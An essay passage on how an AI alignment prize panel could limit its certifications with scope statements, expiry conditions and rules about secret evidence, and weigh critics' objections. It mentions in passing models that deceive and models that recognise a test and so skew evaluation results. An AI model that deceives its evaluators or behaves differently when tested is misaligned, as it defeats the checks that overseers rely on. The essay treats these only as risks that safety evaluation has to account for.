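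Suppose a panel finds that a method removes deception from two models. A developer applies a cheaper version of the method to a much larger model, trains that model further to write software, and announces that it used the prize-winning solution. The announcement could be close to the truth, even though the panel never examined the larger model or the cheaper version.

A scope statement is a written description of exactly what a safety claim covers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require one from authors who make such claims at NeurIPS, with four parts:

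- **The system.** Authors say which version of the model they tested, for example a training checkpoint, a version with its refusals relaxed or the one that customers use.
- **The setting.** Authors say whether they tested it offline, in live use or in a protected copy of the live environment.
- **The surrounding parts.** Authors list the monitoring, filters and human checks in place during the test.
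- **The uncertainty.** Authors state what could make the result misleading, such as errors by an automated grader, or a model that recognises a test.

Authors would also have to weaken any claim whose evidence no outsider can examine, even in confidence. They could mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. If a paper did not adequately justify its secrecy, reviewers would first ask for a revision. If the authors refused to weaken the claim, reviewers would mark the paper down, and they could reject a paper that made a claim in bad faith.

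A prize panel could adopt all of this and add an expiry condition. Its finding might cover two named models, tested offline with monitoring switched off, and expire for any model that is trained further. The winner would agree in the contract not to cite the award in support of other systems, and the panel would publicly correct anyone who did. The contract would not bind developers that never entered, but the panel could still make their exaggerations easy to expose.

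In the earlier formula, a scope statement reduces *F*, the harm from a false award. If a well-publicised statement cut the ratio of harms from 99 to 9, judges would need to be 90% sure instead of 99%. But the statement reduces harm only if people read it, and many more people will see a headline saying that someone has won the alignment prize.

A narrow scope also conflicts with the purpose of a grand prize, because the sponsor wants a method that works on future systems and the panel can certify only what it has tested. The panel could pay the winner because it finds the argument about future systems convincing, and still refuse to certify any future system. That would be honest, but it may disappoint a sponsor who advertised a solution to alignment.

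Some critics will oppose an award however the panel words it. A critic who still puts the ratio of harms at 99 should vote against an entry that she considers 95% likely to work. Others may think that any award makes the public feel safe and weakens support for slowing development. Someone who wanted Friendly AI may object that an aligned system could still serve a malicious user. These objections don't depend on a flaw in the method or the panel, so better judges would not resolve them. The sponsor can print them beside the award, where a government deciding how to act on the award will see them. But if the sponsor gives these critics a veto, it should not tell entrants that a working method can win.
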